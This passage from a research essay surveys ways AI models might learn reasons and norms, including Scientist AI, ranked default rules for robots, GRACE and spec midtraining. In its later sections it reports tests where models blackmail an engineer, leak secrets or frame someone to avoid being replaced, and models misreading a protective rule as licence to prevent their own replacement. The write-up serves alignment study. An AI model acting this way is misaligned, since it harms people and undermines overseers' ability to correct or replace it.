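It is harder to say what "X is true" will come to mean inside the model on subjects where the data contain only assertions and no direct observations of the facts. If a claim is true and sources are right 80% of the time, the model should expect exactly the same texts as if the claim is false and sources are right 20% of the time. To distinguish these possibilities, the model needs more than those texts, such as a prior assumption that people are right more often than not, or other subjects on which it can compare the same sources with measurements.

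Bengio and colleagues reply that many constraints fix the meaning of a factual statement. The meaning has to match that of the statement's paraphrases and translations, preserve what the statement entails and what contradicts it, and fit any relevant measurements. They argue that a nonstandard meaning would make the model's account of the data longer without improving it.

The reply works against a simple reversal of true and false. If the model reversed "the pier is sound" and "the beam is sound", it would also have to reverse "both are sound". But "they are not both sound" differs from "both are unsound", because one might be sound and the other not. A model that reversed everything would therefore get the word "and" wrong.

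It works less well against a subtler change, in which "X is true" comes to mean "well-informed people accept X". The opinions of well-informed people are mostly consistent, survive translation and agree with most measurements. They differ from the truth only where these people are mistaken, which is where an independent estimate would be most valuable. If there are many measurements, some will contradict the mistaken opinion, but if there are none, the opinion may explain the texts even better than the truth does, because it more directly causes what people write.

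The 2026 paper suggests testing this premise by asking about the same claim in factual wording and as a communication act, checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and trying subjects where factual wording was rare in training. These tests would detect a model that confuses the two wordings, but a model that had substituted expert opinion for truth could pass most of them. A better test for such a model would be to choose a question on which experts were wrong, withhold the measurements that corrected them, and see whether the Predictor disagrees with the experts where the remaining evidence favors a different answer.

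### Whether anyone can build the rewriting

Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must do but do not provide the program. Attributing a sentence to its author seems feasible, since existing language models could do most of the attribution. Deciding what counts as a fact is harder. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact that should be worded as one, yet it also treats scientific theories that reach the model through publications as communication acts. LawZero illustrates factual statements with the claim that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, although no one measured this directly or proved it as a theorem.

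Mistakes here matter because a Bayesian learner treats its observations as certain. For example, the program might classify the three reports about the bridge as direct measurements and record as a fact that the beam is too weak. If it later emerges that all three people used the same broken gauge, the model cannot withdraw that fact. If the program had recorded only that three people reported a weak beam, the news about the gauge would remove the support their reports gave, as a defeater should. It is safer to record a measurement as what the gauge displayed and let the model infer the state of the beam.

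The paper's rule of treating doubtful cases as communication acts guards against this error. But it also leaves fewer observed facts, which fix the meaning of factual wording elsewhere, so a cautious program makes the previous premise harder to satisfy. A program that accepts doubtful claims as facts, however, gives the model falsehoods that it cannot unlearn. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and suggest checking data quality and using greater uncertainty where the stakes are high.

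### The state of the experiments

Nobody seems to have published a test of a Predictor trained this way. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and lists testing the rewriting and its assumptions about meaning as future work. It cites an early implementation of training towards a posterior, a 2022 method by Tristan Deleu and colleagues that estimates which causal diagrams fit a dataset. That method works with a fixed set of variables, which is a much smaller task than assigning probabilities to arbitrary English sentences.

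The one experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether language models can locate a disturbance in their own internal activity. The researchers disturbed the activity of existing models at one sentence of a text and asked the models which sentence it was. Models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters could easily identify it. This is some evidence that a model can report on its own internal states, but it does not show that a model can learn to distinguish whether a claim is true from whether it is asserted.

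Cost is one obstacle. The design involves training a Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, and Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, notes that this would be expensive at full scale. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data could provide preliminary evidence. Such an experiment would be informative even with a small model if it used a subject with a common misconception and a known answer.

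### Knowledge that the answers leave out

A model might represent information internally that its answers don't reflect. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of extracting such information, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Ordinary training makes this difficult because rewarding answers that look right to people may produce a model that predicts what people would think.

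Scientist AI offers a partial remedy because its explanations consist of statements in ordinary language, and it calculates its answer using the probabilities of those statements. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the notice is out of date" and 0.9 to "the three measurements were independent and reliable", it cannot consistently assign 0.9 to "the bridge will hold", and the training objective should penalise the combination. Such an explanation therefore comes closer to passing the basis test than an ordinary rationale does.

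Two gaps remain. A direct answer comes without an explanation, and, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the network may contain information that never appears in a statement. The summary of a talk by Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The claim that it won't lie depends on the Predictor being close to the posterior and on factual wording meaning what it should.

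### Recovering the next token

Bengio and colleagues argue that replacing the objective need not lose the abilities that come from predicting text. Next-token prediction is still recoverable, they say, because the rewritten data contain everything the original text did, plus information about its source. For any unfinished text and any token, one can form the statement that the text continues with that token. The probability the Predictor assigns to this statement is the token's probability. If the eleventh text about the bridge has reached "Can it bear a lorry? My answer is", the statements for "yes" and "no" should get 0.7 and 0.3.

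The construction shows that a perfect Predictor could in principle do what a language model does. In practice, a language model computes the probabilities of all 100,000 tokens on its list at once, while the Predictor would need a separate question for each token unless its designers found a shortcut. Its approximate probabilities might also not add up to 1. The paper presents recovering the language model's probabilities as a requirement for whoever builds the system, and has not tested it.

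A Predictor that can recover the next token still has to model copiers, salesmen and superstitions as thoroughly as a base model does, so most of the descriptive task remains. The difference is that a user can ask about the bridge without asking what someone would write about it.

### The safety theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns a Predictor that works behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer that the Predictor itself estimates would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk above a set limit. The theorem states that

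P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The bound follows from these definitions by simple algebra, and the substantive claim is that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues reason that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. If harming 100 chatbot users took 100 wrong safety judgments per user, and one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, the probability of a Predictor making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, assuming the mistakes were independent.

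This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The mistakes might not be independent, because a single false belief, for instance that a harmful kind of advice is soothing, could produce all 10,000 at once. Neither C nor R can be computed in practice. The theorem also measures risk by the posterior, so it does not protect against a danger that the data don't reveal.

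### Moral claims

The rewriting turns "torture is wrong" into a record that a particular person said so. Bengio and colleagues consider this neutral, because people who disagree about whether moral claims can be true still agree that someone made the statement. They add that their system is not guaranteed to converge on the moral truth, even if moral claims are definitely true or false. Their argument for accuracy applies only to claims that are definitely one or the other.

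The record is neutral, but deciding which statements get a truth variable is not. The design adds the variable "X is true" to the explanation whenever someone asserts a claim X, but not when someone merely expresses a preference, such as that red is the best colour. The designers therefore have to decide whether to treat "torture is wrong" as a claim or a preference. If they leave the truth variable out, the Predictor can estimate only who condemns torture and why. If they include it, the Predictor will also estimate the probability that torture is wrong, but it is unclear what evidence would change that estimate.

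Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977) argues that we can explain moral judgments without assuming moral facts. When a physicist sees a vapour trail and judges that a proton has passed, the proton helps explain her judgment. But when someone sees children setting fire to a cat and judges this to be wrong, Harman held, her upbringing and psychology can explain the judgment without our assuming that the act is wrong. If so, a learner that keeps only the variables it needs to explain assertions would leave out moral truths. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things, since Hitler's depravity helps explain both what he did and why people think him depraved. If Sturgeon is right, a moral variable could help explain assertions, but a variable that described Hitler's cruelty in purely psychological terms might predict the same texts.

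Changing the objective deals with many other problems but doesn't close the gap between facts and norms. LawZero accepts this and writes that training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. The Predictor could estimate whether an action would breach a given moral principle without being motivated to follow it. For the lorry driver, it could estimate that the bridge has a 1/17 probability of holding and that the detour takes an hour. These estimates are strong evidential reasons, but someone still has to make the practical judgment that an hour matters less than a life. The designers make such judgments when they decide which harms the guardrail should prevent and how much risk it should allow.

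## Writing norms and reasons as explicit rules

Scientist AI leaves it to people to judge that an hour's detour matters less than a life. Some researchers want to write such judgments into the system as explicit rules. They argue that developers must build norms in because data about what people do and approve of cannot supply them.

### Principles from philosophy, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that training a machine to copy observed values commits the naturalistic fallacy, because it ignores Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users and answered racist and misogynistic messages with similar ones. They argue that choosing better people to copy would not be enough, because people who sincerely oppose discrimination still make biased hiring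 decisions, and studies have found that irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists about as much as anyone else. Developers would also need a standard for deciding whom to copy, and learning that standard from data would be circular.

In their proposal, moral philosophy supplies the principles and machine learning the facts. One of the three principles is the generalization principle. It requires that people who act for certain reasons be able to believe, rationally, that everyone with those reasons could do the same. If C(a) stands for the reasons of an agent a and A(a) for the action, the plan passes only if

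◇ₐ P[ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ]

Here ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, a must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the plan while a's own reasons still held and a still acted on them.

Suppose the designers of a self-driving ambulance program it to use its siren and lights whenever this would get it to its destination sooner. If all ambulances did this, even on routine trips, other drivers might stop giving way. The siren would then save no time, and the reason for using it would disappear. Whether drivers would react this way is a factual question that a survey could help answer. If they would, the plan is unethical. A descriptive learner is well suited to predicting how drivers would react, but the judgment about what the ambulance ought to do comes from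 the principle.

Whether a plan passes the test depends on how the designers state their reasons. A plan to use the siren only when a patient's life is at risk would probably pass. To stop people from tailoring their reasons to the test, Kim and colleagues require the stated reasons to be the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the act. A shoplifter therefore can't pass by saying that his plan covers only wristwatches. But someone has to decide which conditions in a program count as its reasons. The paper shows how to combine a norm with data once we have the norm, and does not try to defend the principles themselves.

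Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2021), make a similar distinction in a system that learns norms from what people tell it, storing what is normal separately from what is required. Suppose someone tells such a system that most cyclists on a street ride on the pavement, but that they should ride on the road. Evidence that more cyclists ride on the pavement would then strengthen the first claim without weakening the second. Training with log loss doesn't separate them, since both sentences are text to predict. Separate storage prevents common behaviour from changing the requirement, but the requirement still comes from a person who may be wrong.

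### Reasons as ranked default rules

A set of rules needs a way to handle conflicting duties. The philosopher John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) treats a reason as a default rule, which leads from a fact to an action unless a more important rule overrides it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses his logic to guide a simulated delivery robot. We call this example the rescue case, to distinguish it from the example of the lorry and the bridge.

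The robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge across a river. If it moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. People also fall in by accident, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out in time. Two rules cover these dangers:

person on the bridge → wait

person drowning → rescue

In the hard case, someone on the bridge blocks the robot's way to a drowning person, so the robot cannot both wait and rescue.

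In Horty's logic, we start with a set of rules the robot might follow and ask which rules would then bind it. For a rule to bind, the fact it mentions must hold, its action must be compatible with the rules in the set, and no higher-ranked rule whose fact also holds may demand something incompatible. The set is acceptable if the binding rules are exactly the ones in it. The hard case has four sets to check.

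| Rules the robot follows | Binding rules without a ranking | Binding rules if rescue ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Rescue |
| Wait | Wait | None |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both | None | None |

Without a ranking, "wait" and "rescue" are each acceptable alone, and the robot picks one at random. If rescue ranks higher, only "rescue" is acceptable.

The ranking deals with rebutting defeaters, which favour a different action. An undercutting defeater has to take effect before the logic runs. If the figure in the water turns out to be a dummy, something must first remove "person drowning" from the robot's list of facts.

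### Learning from a judge

Baum and colleagues' robot starts with no rules, since they do not expect anyone to write a complete rulebook in advance. A moral judge, either a person or a program, corrects the robot's mistakes by naming the duty it missed and the fact that gave rise to that duty. If the robot has no rule linking the two, it adds one. It then ranks that rule above every rule it was following when it made the mistake.

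Suppose the robot has both rules but no ranking, and it happens to pick "wait". A filter called a shield removes the move towards the drowning person and leaves the moves compatible with waiting, so the robot stays where it is. The judge then tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The robot already has this rule, so it only changes the ranking, putting rescue above waiting. Next time it will go to the rescue, even if it pushes someone off the bridge on the way.

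One correction is enough here because the judge states which fact mattered. A learner that only received approval for a rescue might connect it with where the person fell in or the colour of his coat. The child who saw people scolded for dropping litter needed several examples to favour one rule over another, because nobody told her the reason.

The procedure works less well if judges disagree. Suppose a second judge sees the robot push someone and objects that it should have waited, because a person was on the bridge. Applied as written, the procedure would add a ranking of waiting above rescue without removing the earlier ranking of rescue above waiting. Each rule would then defeat the other and neither would be binding, so the robot could ignore both people and deliver its package. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to later research.

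### What the robot did

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a version of this robot. She trained one network to deliver packages, another to rescue people and a third, the bridge guard, to predict which moves would push someone off. The judge was a program that already contained both rules and ranked rescue higher. For comparison, she trained a second robot on a single reward that combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing. She tested each robot for 1,000 episodes.

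| Result | Robot with rules | Robot trained on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The robot with rules faced conflicting duties in 44 episodes and pushed 44 people, so it did what its ranking required. The other robot got better results. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person. It had also learned where someone was going to fall in, and it went there beforehand.

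Dargasz regards both habits as overfitting, meaning that the robot had learned peculiarities of one simulation that would not carry over to the real world. She assumes that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat, so it was reasonable to put rescue first. Her explanation is convincing for the habit involving where people fell in, but less so for the waiting, because a rescuer who can tell that there is time has an excellent reason to wait, and the two rules cannot express that reason.

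This is a drawback in her tests with random drowning times, where the ranking stayed the same even when most rescue attempts failed. She started the robot in the conflict 1,000 times and gave each push a 50% chance of knocking the person off the bridge. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the robot pushed someone off 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When the chance was 30%, it pushed someone off 450 times and completed only 413 rescues.

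Dargasz sees an advantage in this constancy. A robot trained on reward might change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, for no moral reason. But she grants that probable consequences should be able to count. The principles of Kim and colleagues can also fail to account for how likely an outcome is. In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Their principle of respect for autonomy requires the driver to brake even if the car behind will probably hit him, because it might not.

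A judge could add a more specific rule, for instance that the robot should wait if the person in the water is calm and the bridge is about to clear. This would lengthen the list of rules, but people could inspect and dispute the threshold for waiting more easily than if it were hidden in a reward.

### Separate modules for an assistant

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to other AI agents, including language models. They object that an ordinary agent mixes its goals and norms in one network, where nobody can see or contest how it weighs them. GRACE has three modules. The Moral Module applies the ranked rules and lists the permitted types of action, such as "protect this information". The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action. The Guard blocks the action if it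 does not fit a permitted type.

They illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the privacy rule prevents the assistant from passing it to the emergency services, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser, acting as the judge, replies that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

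In another message, the patient says the same but asks the assistant not to intervene. The duty to report conflicts with the duty to follow the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The Moral Module permits either action, so in the gravest situation in the example, the decision is left to the original agent, the network that the rules were supposed to constrain. Jahn and colleagues treat this as useful flexibility, since the network can estimate how serious the danger is. Developers could also search the list for unranked conflicts before releasing the system, which they cannot do with a network's weights.

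The case for GRACE is still mainly conceptual. Jahn and colleagues cite two working prototypes, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but report no evaluation of the full system. They plan to measure how much the rules reduce performance, how reliably agents follow them, and whether real human overseers can give the advice the system needs.

### Who the judge is

As with rubrics, the quality of the rules depends on the judge. A slave-owner could teach a robot to return anyone who ran away, and the robot would have a readable reason for doing so. Baum and colleagues distinguish between actions that the agent's own reasons support and actions that the reasons that actually exist support. Their filter guarantees only that the agent's own reasons support an action.

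By Kim and colleagues' standard, learning from a judge might itself seem to commit the naturalistic fallacy, because "the judge said that the robot should have waited" is a fact about the judge. Baum and colleagues can reply that the judge supplies a normative premise, which still needs a defence but can at least be disputed.

Dargasz accepts that programming the judge in advance is in tension with the aim of not relying on a settled moral theory. She thinks people should eventually take over the role, but not just any group. She warns that just following public opinion would treat popularity as the source of moral authority. She suggests involving ethicists. The studies of ethicists' biases that Kim and colleagues cite give reason for caution here, though they do not show that ethicists' considered arguments are as unreliable as their quick intuitions. She also suggests starting with rules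 that many moral theories support, which would at least limit what a bad judge could do.

### Recognising a case and covering enough of them

In the rescue case, the simulator supplies facts such as "person drowning", and Baum and colleagues assume a list of the moves that count as carrying out each duty. A therapy assistant has neither. If a patient writes that he won't need next week's appointment, he may be going on holiday or planning to kill himself. A language model would probably have to decide whether the message falls under "foreseeable harm" before any rule could apply, and it might respond to alarming words rather than to the danger. Explicit rules therefore don't settle whether the model is sensitive to reasons.

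Mistakes at this stage can also damage the rules. Suppose the robot overlooks a drowning person and the judge corrects it. Under Baum and colleagues' procedure, the robot already has the rescue rule, so it moves that rule above the one it was following, even though the ranking did not cause the mistake. Developers could probably fix this by having the system check, before it changes any rules, whether it had registered the relevant fact that the judge named.

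A network can also learn a duty differently from how a person understands it. Dargasz's judge took the duty not to push anyone to mean staying off the bridge, or stopping on it, while somebody else was there. The bridge guard had learned only to prevent collisions, because its training penalised nothing else. The judge could therefore complain even when the robot had derived the right duty.

Defenders can reply that recognising a case is a factual matter, which data can help with. The reply works for drowning, since a developer can collect examples and find out what happened. It works less well for a condition such as "treats the patient disrespectfully", because deciding whether it holds is already a moral judgment.

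The number of rules is a further difficulty. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might need ranking, and a thousand rules form 499,500. Baum and colleagues' procedure also checks every possible set of rules, and 20 rules can form more than a million sets. A better algorithm could avoid much of this work, and most pairs will never conflict. Kim and colleagues point out that engineers already maintain very large rule-based programs, such as the more than 100,000 lines of code in an ordinary car. Most of that code, however, handles readings with fixed meanings, while people can describe a danger in countless ways. Jahn and colleagues agree that nobody could list all the rules for therapy in advance, so they rely on corrections. But each correction comes after a mistake, and with a suicidal patient the first mistake may be fatal.

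Explicit rules also help more with practical reasons than with evidential ones. A developer can easily write "state only what the evidence supports", but the rule does not help a model work out what the evidence supports.

### Whether the learner itself responds to reasons

Another of Dargasz's experiments shows that adding the filter only after training can keep the robot from making deliveries. She put a person permanently on one of two bridges and trained the delivery network without the filter. When she then switched the filter on, the robot kept trying to enter the occupied bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When she trained the network with the filter on, the robot took the other bridge and delivered every time.

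She then moved the person to that other bridge. The rules had not changed, but the bridge guard had not trained on this arrangement and failed to detect the danger. The robot pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 episodes. The delivery network had learned which bridge was open, and it did not respond to the person when the guard failed. The robot trained on reward also did badly in this test, pushing the person off 195 times and making only 477 deliveries.

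One reply is that we should judge the whole system. If a pharmacist stops every dangerous prescription, the hospital responds to the dangers even if one of its doctors does not. By the same standard, Dargasz's robot largely passes the separation, defeat and basis tests within its small vocabulary. It starts a rescue when someone is drowning, lets a higher-ranked duty defeat a lower one, and chooses its task because of a rule that anyone can read. This is a reasonable way to assess a product, provided the filter always stays in place and recognises the situation.

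A second reply is that the learner could also learn the reasons. In GRACE, the Moral Module can send its justifications to the original agent so the agent can learn why certain actions are forbidden. If the agent is a language model, it can use these justifications as text. No published test shows whether such a model would keep avoiding the forbidden actions without the Guard.

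## Keeping the objective and changing the data

A network that works behind explicit rules still has to learn from data to recognise the cases those rules cover, and developers can try to teach it the norms themselves in the same way. Log loss rewards matching the frequencies in the training text, so a developer can change what training rewards by changing the text, without changing the formula for the loss. If the developer deletes six of the seven copies in the bridge example, one text in four says "yes" and the best prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.25. The developer could instead use records of many bridges with the same evidence for and against them, each stating whether the bridge held. About one record in seventeen would then say "yes", and the best prediction would be about 1/17, which is what the evidence supports.

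Nobody has such records for most questions, and a model will also face questions unlike any in its training data. So it matters which data can teach a model a norm, and how far the model will apply that norm beyond the cases in the data.

### Judging facts and judging violations

Kim and colleagues wanted norms to come from principles and facts from data. This suggests labeling data for a rule cheaply by asking people whether an item has the relevant features and having a program work out whether it breaks the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with asking people directly whether the item breaks the rule.

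They wrote four simple codes, for clothing at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants, who didn't see the code, said which features an item had, and the item counted as a violation if they reported any of the three prohibited features. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked out the features that justified their answer. For each code, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

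The two methods should in principle give the same labels, but the answers of people who judged only the features implied more violations. The difference averaged between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Part of the difference might arise because three questions give a participant three chances to tick something by mistake, but 11 of the 12 features also individually got more ticks from people who had not seen the rule. The difference remained when another group judged the features after learning what the judgments were for, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school.

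Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment might harm somebody. If p is the probability that a feature is present, it makes sense to report a violation only when

p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 2/3, so someone who thinks a dog is 60% likely to count as large would tick "large" on a questionnaire but would not report its owner. The experiment did not measure how bad people considered each error, but the explanation fits the direction of the results.

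The difference also appeared when the researchers trained the same kind of network on each set of labels and tested it against people's direct judgments of new items. Networks trained on the feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the data. On forum comments, switching to direct judgments raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger network.

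Since only the labels differed, this is good evidence that a norm can enter a model through its data. The norm here was how workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, apply a rule. Their leniency may be right for dress codes but wrong for other rules. A school that bans peanuts, for example, would probably want to know about any meal with a 20% chance of containing them.

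### Predicting people before and after post-training

Post-training also changes what a model learns from, on a much larger scale, and this affects how well the model predicts people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and post-trained models from the same developers predicted 10,050 decisions by human players. The players divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller's claims, and played two standard matrix games ten times against the same opponent. In the trust game, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer gradually learns how honest the seller is.

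The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far. They took the probability of "yes", divided it by the total probability of the permitted answers, and measured how closely the result correlated with what the players did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. The totals in the table vary because the researchers excluded pairs that gave unusable predictions.

| Decisions to predict | Won by the base model | Won by the post-trained model |
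|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models therefore predicted people better in isolated decisions and much worse in long interactions. The same reversal occurred within bargaining games. Post-trained models predicted better in the first round, before the players had any history, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models predicted better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. So post-training had not simply damaged the models' ability to predict. The wording of the prompt did not explain the base models' advantage either, because they still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the researchers told both models to predict what a human would do.

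Shapira and colleagues explain the change with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. If q₀(x) is the base model's probability for an answer x, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best probabilities are

q*(x) ∝ q₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose a base model predicts that a player whose opponent has just cheated will retaliate with probability 0.6 and cooperate with probability 0.4. If cooperating earns one more point of reward than retaliating and β is 0.5, the odds of cooperation rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.83. This makes the model more pleasant to deal with but worse at predicting people who hold grudges.

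The paper's title overstates what the post-trained models have learned. "Normative" covers both what reviewers approve of and what game theory recommends, and these can differ. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, game theory recommends betraying the other player, while reviewers would presumably prefer cooperation. Post-trained models were closer to the theory than base models in one-round games, but the study does not separate the two standards, and neither standard determines what a player ought to do. Post-training also usually changes the loss along with the data, so these results cannot show whether the data or the loss moved the models away from describing what people do.

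### Training on an explained specification

Model spec midtraining uses log loss on both documents and example conversations. It starts from a specification, a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its specification for Claude models a constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trace some of the differences between these two documents to a disagreement over whether to give a model clear rules or cultivate good judgment.

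Developers usually fine-tune a model on conversations that follow the specification. Li and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, first generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. They train the model to predict these documents as it would any other text, then fine-tune it on conversations.

In their simplest experiment, they trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained an assistant's preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses the preferences. The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second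 took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

The conversations fit both values equally well, just as past sums fit both plus and quus. Which value a model learned therefore depended on the documents, which changed what it had learned before it was trained on the conversations. The documents gave an explanatory reason, namely why an assistant of this kind likes cream cheese. The method did not require affordability to be a good reason to prefer a cheese, and it worked just as well for the other value.

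Li and colleagues then tried a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent reads in its messages that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained how a fear of termination can distort judgment and why "the end justifies the means" is a poor rule for a system with limited knowledge. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges with no tools or emails, so the test was quite unlike the training.

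They compared their method with a version of deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. In deliberative alignment, a model generates example responses with the specification in its context, along with rationales that discuss the relevant parts. Developers then remove the specification and train the model on the rationales and responses, so that it learns to recall the specification and reason from it. The table gives the share of test runs in which the model took a harmful action.

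| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with rationales, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The comparison omits the reinforcement learning that follows the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. The lead also depends on the amount of fine-tuning. With 80,000 example conversations, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions whether or not it had trained on the documents, as long as the examples included rationales. So for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of examples it needed, by a factor of about ten. The Qwen models had also already been post-trained by their developers, so the cheese experiment is the purer test of what log loss can do.

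In a further experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether the reasons mattered or only the amount of detail. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One stated the rules alone, one explained the values behind them, and one broke each rule into many subrules to match the length of the explained version. They trained on equal amounts of text about each. Both longer specifications reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules.

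Subrules and explanations differed more in their effect on how often the models misused their own policies. A model might treat a rule about protecting users as permission to prevent its own replacement, for example. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reasoned this way 20% of the time. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is the experiment's best evidence that explaining rules helps in a way that adding detail does not. It makes sense, because a model that has learned a rule's purpose has some basis for rejecting a reading that defeats it, whereas subrules help only if one of them covers the case.

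### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic researchers reached a similar conclusion while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios where the model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option in 22% of runs across the three scenarios.

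The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant avoided the harmful option. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses while instructing the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant took the same kind of action as before but discussed its ethics and values more. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

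| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right action in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Right action with reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the examples in the last row, the model gives advice rather than facing a dilemma itself. In one, a user who protects a power grid from hackers asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. An earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers, but recent attacks had moved faster than staff could approve countermeasures. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused the earlier blackout, suggests separate limits for reversible and risky measures, and points out that approval could be made faster. The model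 trained on such advice also did best on the overall measure of bad behaviour in a broader automated assessment, which covered situations much further from the tests.

Three million tokens did as much as 85 million, even though the advice bore little resemblance to the tests. Conversations about power grids and copyright disputes could not have taught the model merely to recognise blackmail scenarios. The result suggests that the model learned something general from the advice, although it does not identify what.

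The reasoning in these examples is the explanation the user can read, since Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's private rationales. Testing whether such explanations produce a model's choices or only accompany them requires other experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents, as Li and colleagues did. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Ordinary-looking documents worked better than conversations for teaching the constitution's content. The researchers suspect this is because models already learn facts about the world from documents, whereas a conversation in which an assistant answers questions about its constitution might teach the model that assistants make up such answers.

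### When other training intervenes

Training on later data can undo the norms that developers taught a model through earlier data. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew must have enough skill for the voyage and must not have made too many trips that week. Among the crews that qualify, the charter favours the one with the fewest voyages that year. It never mentions price. Other models trained on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

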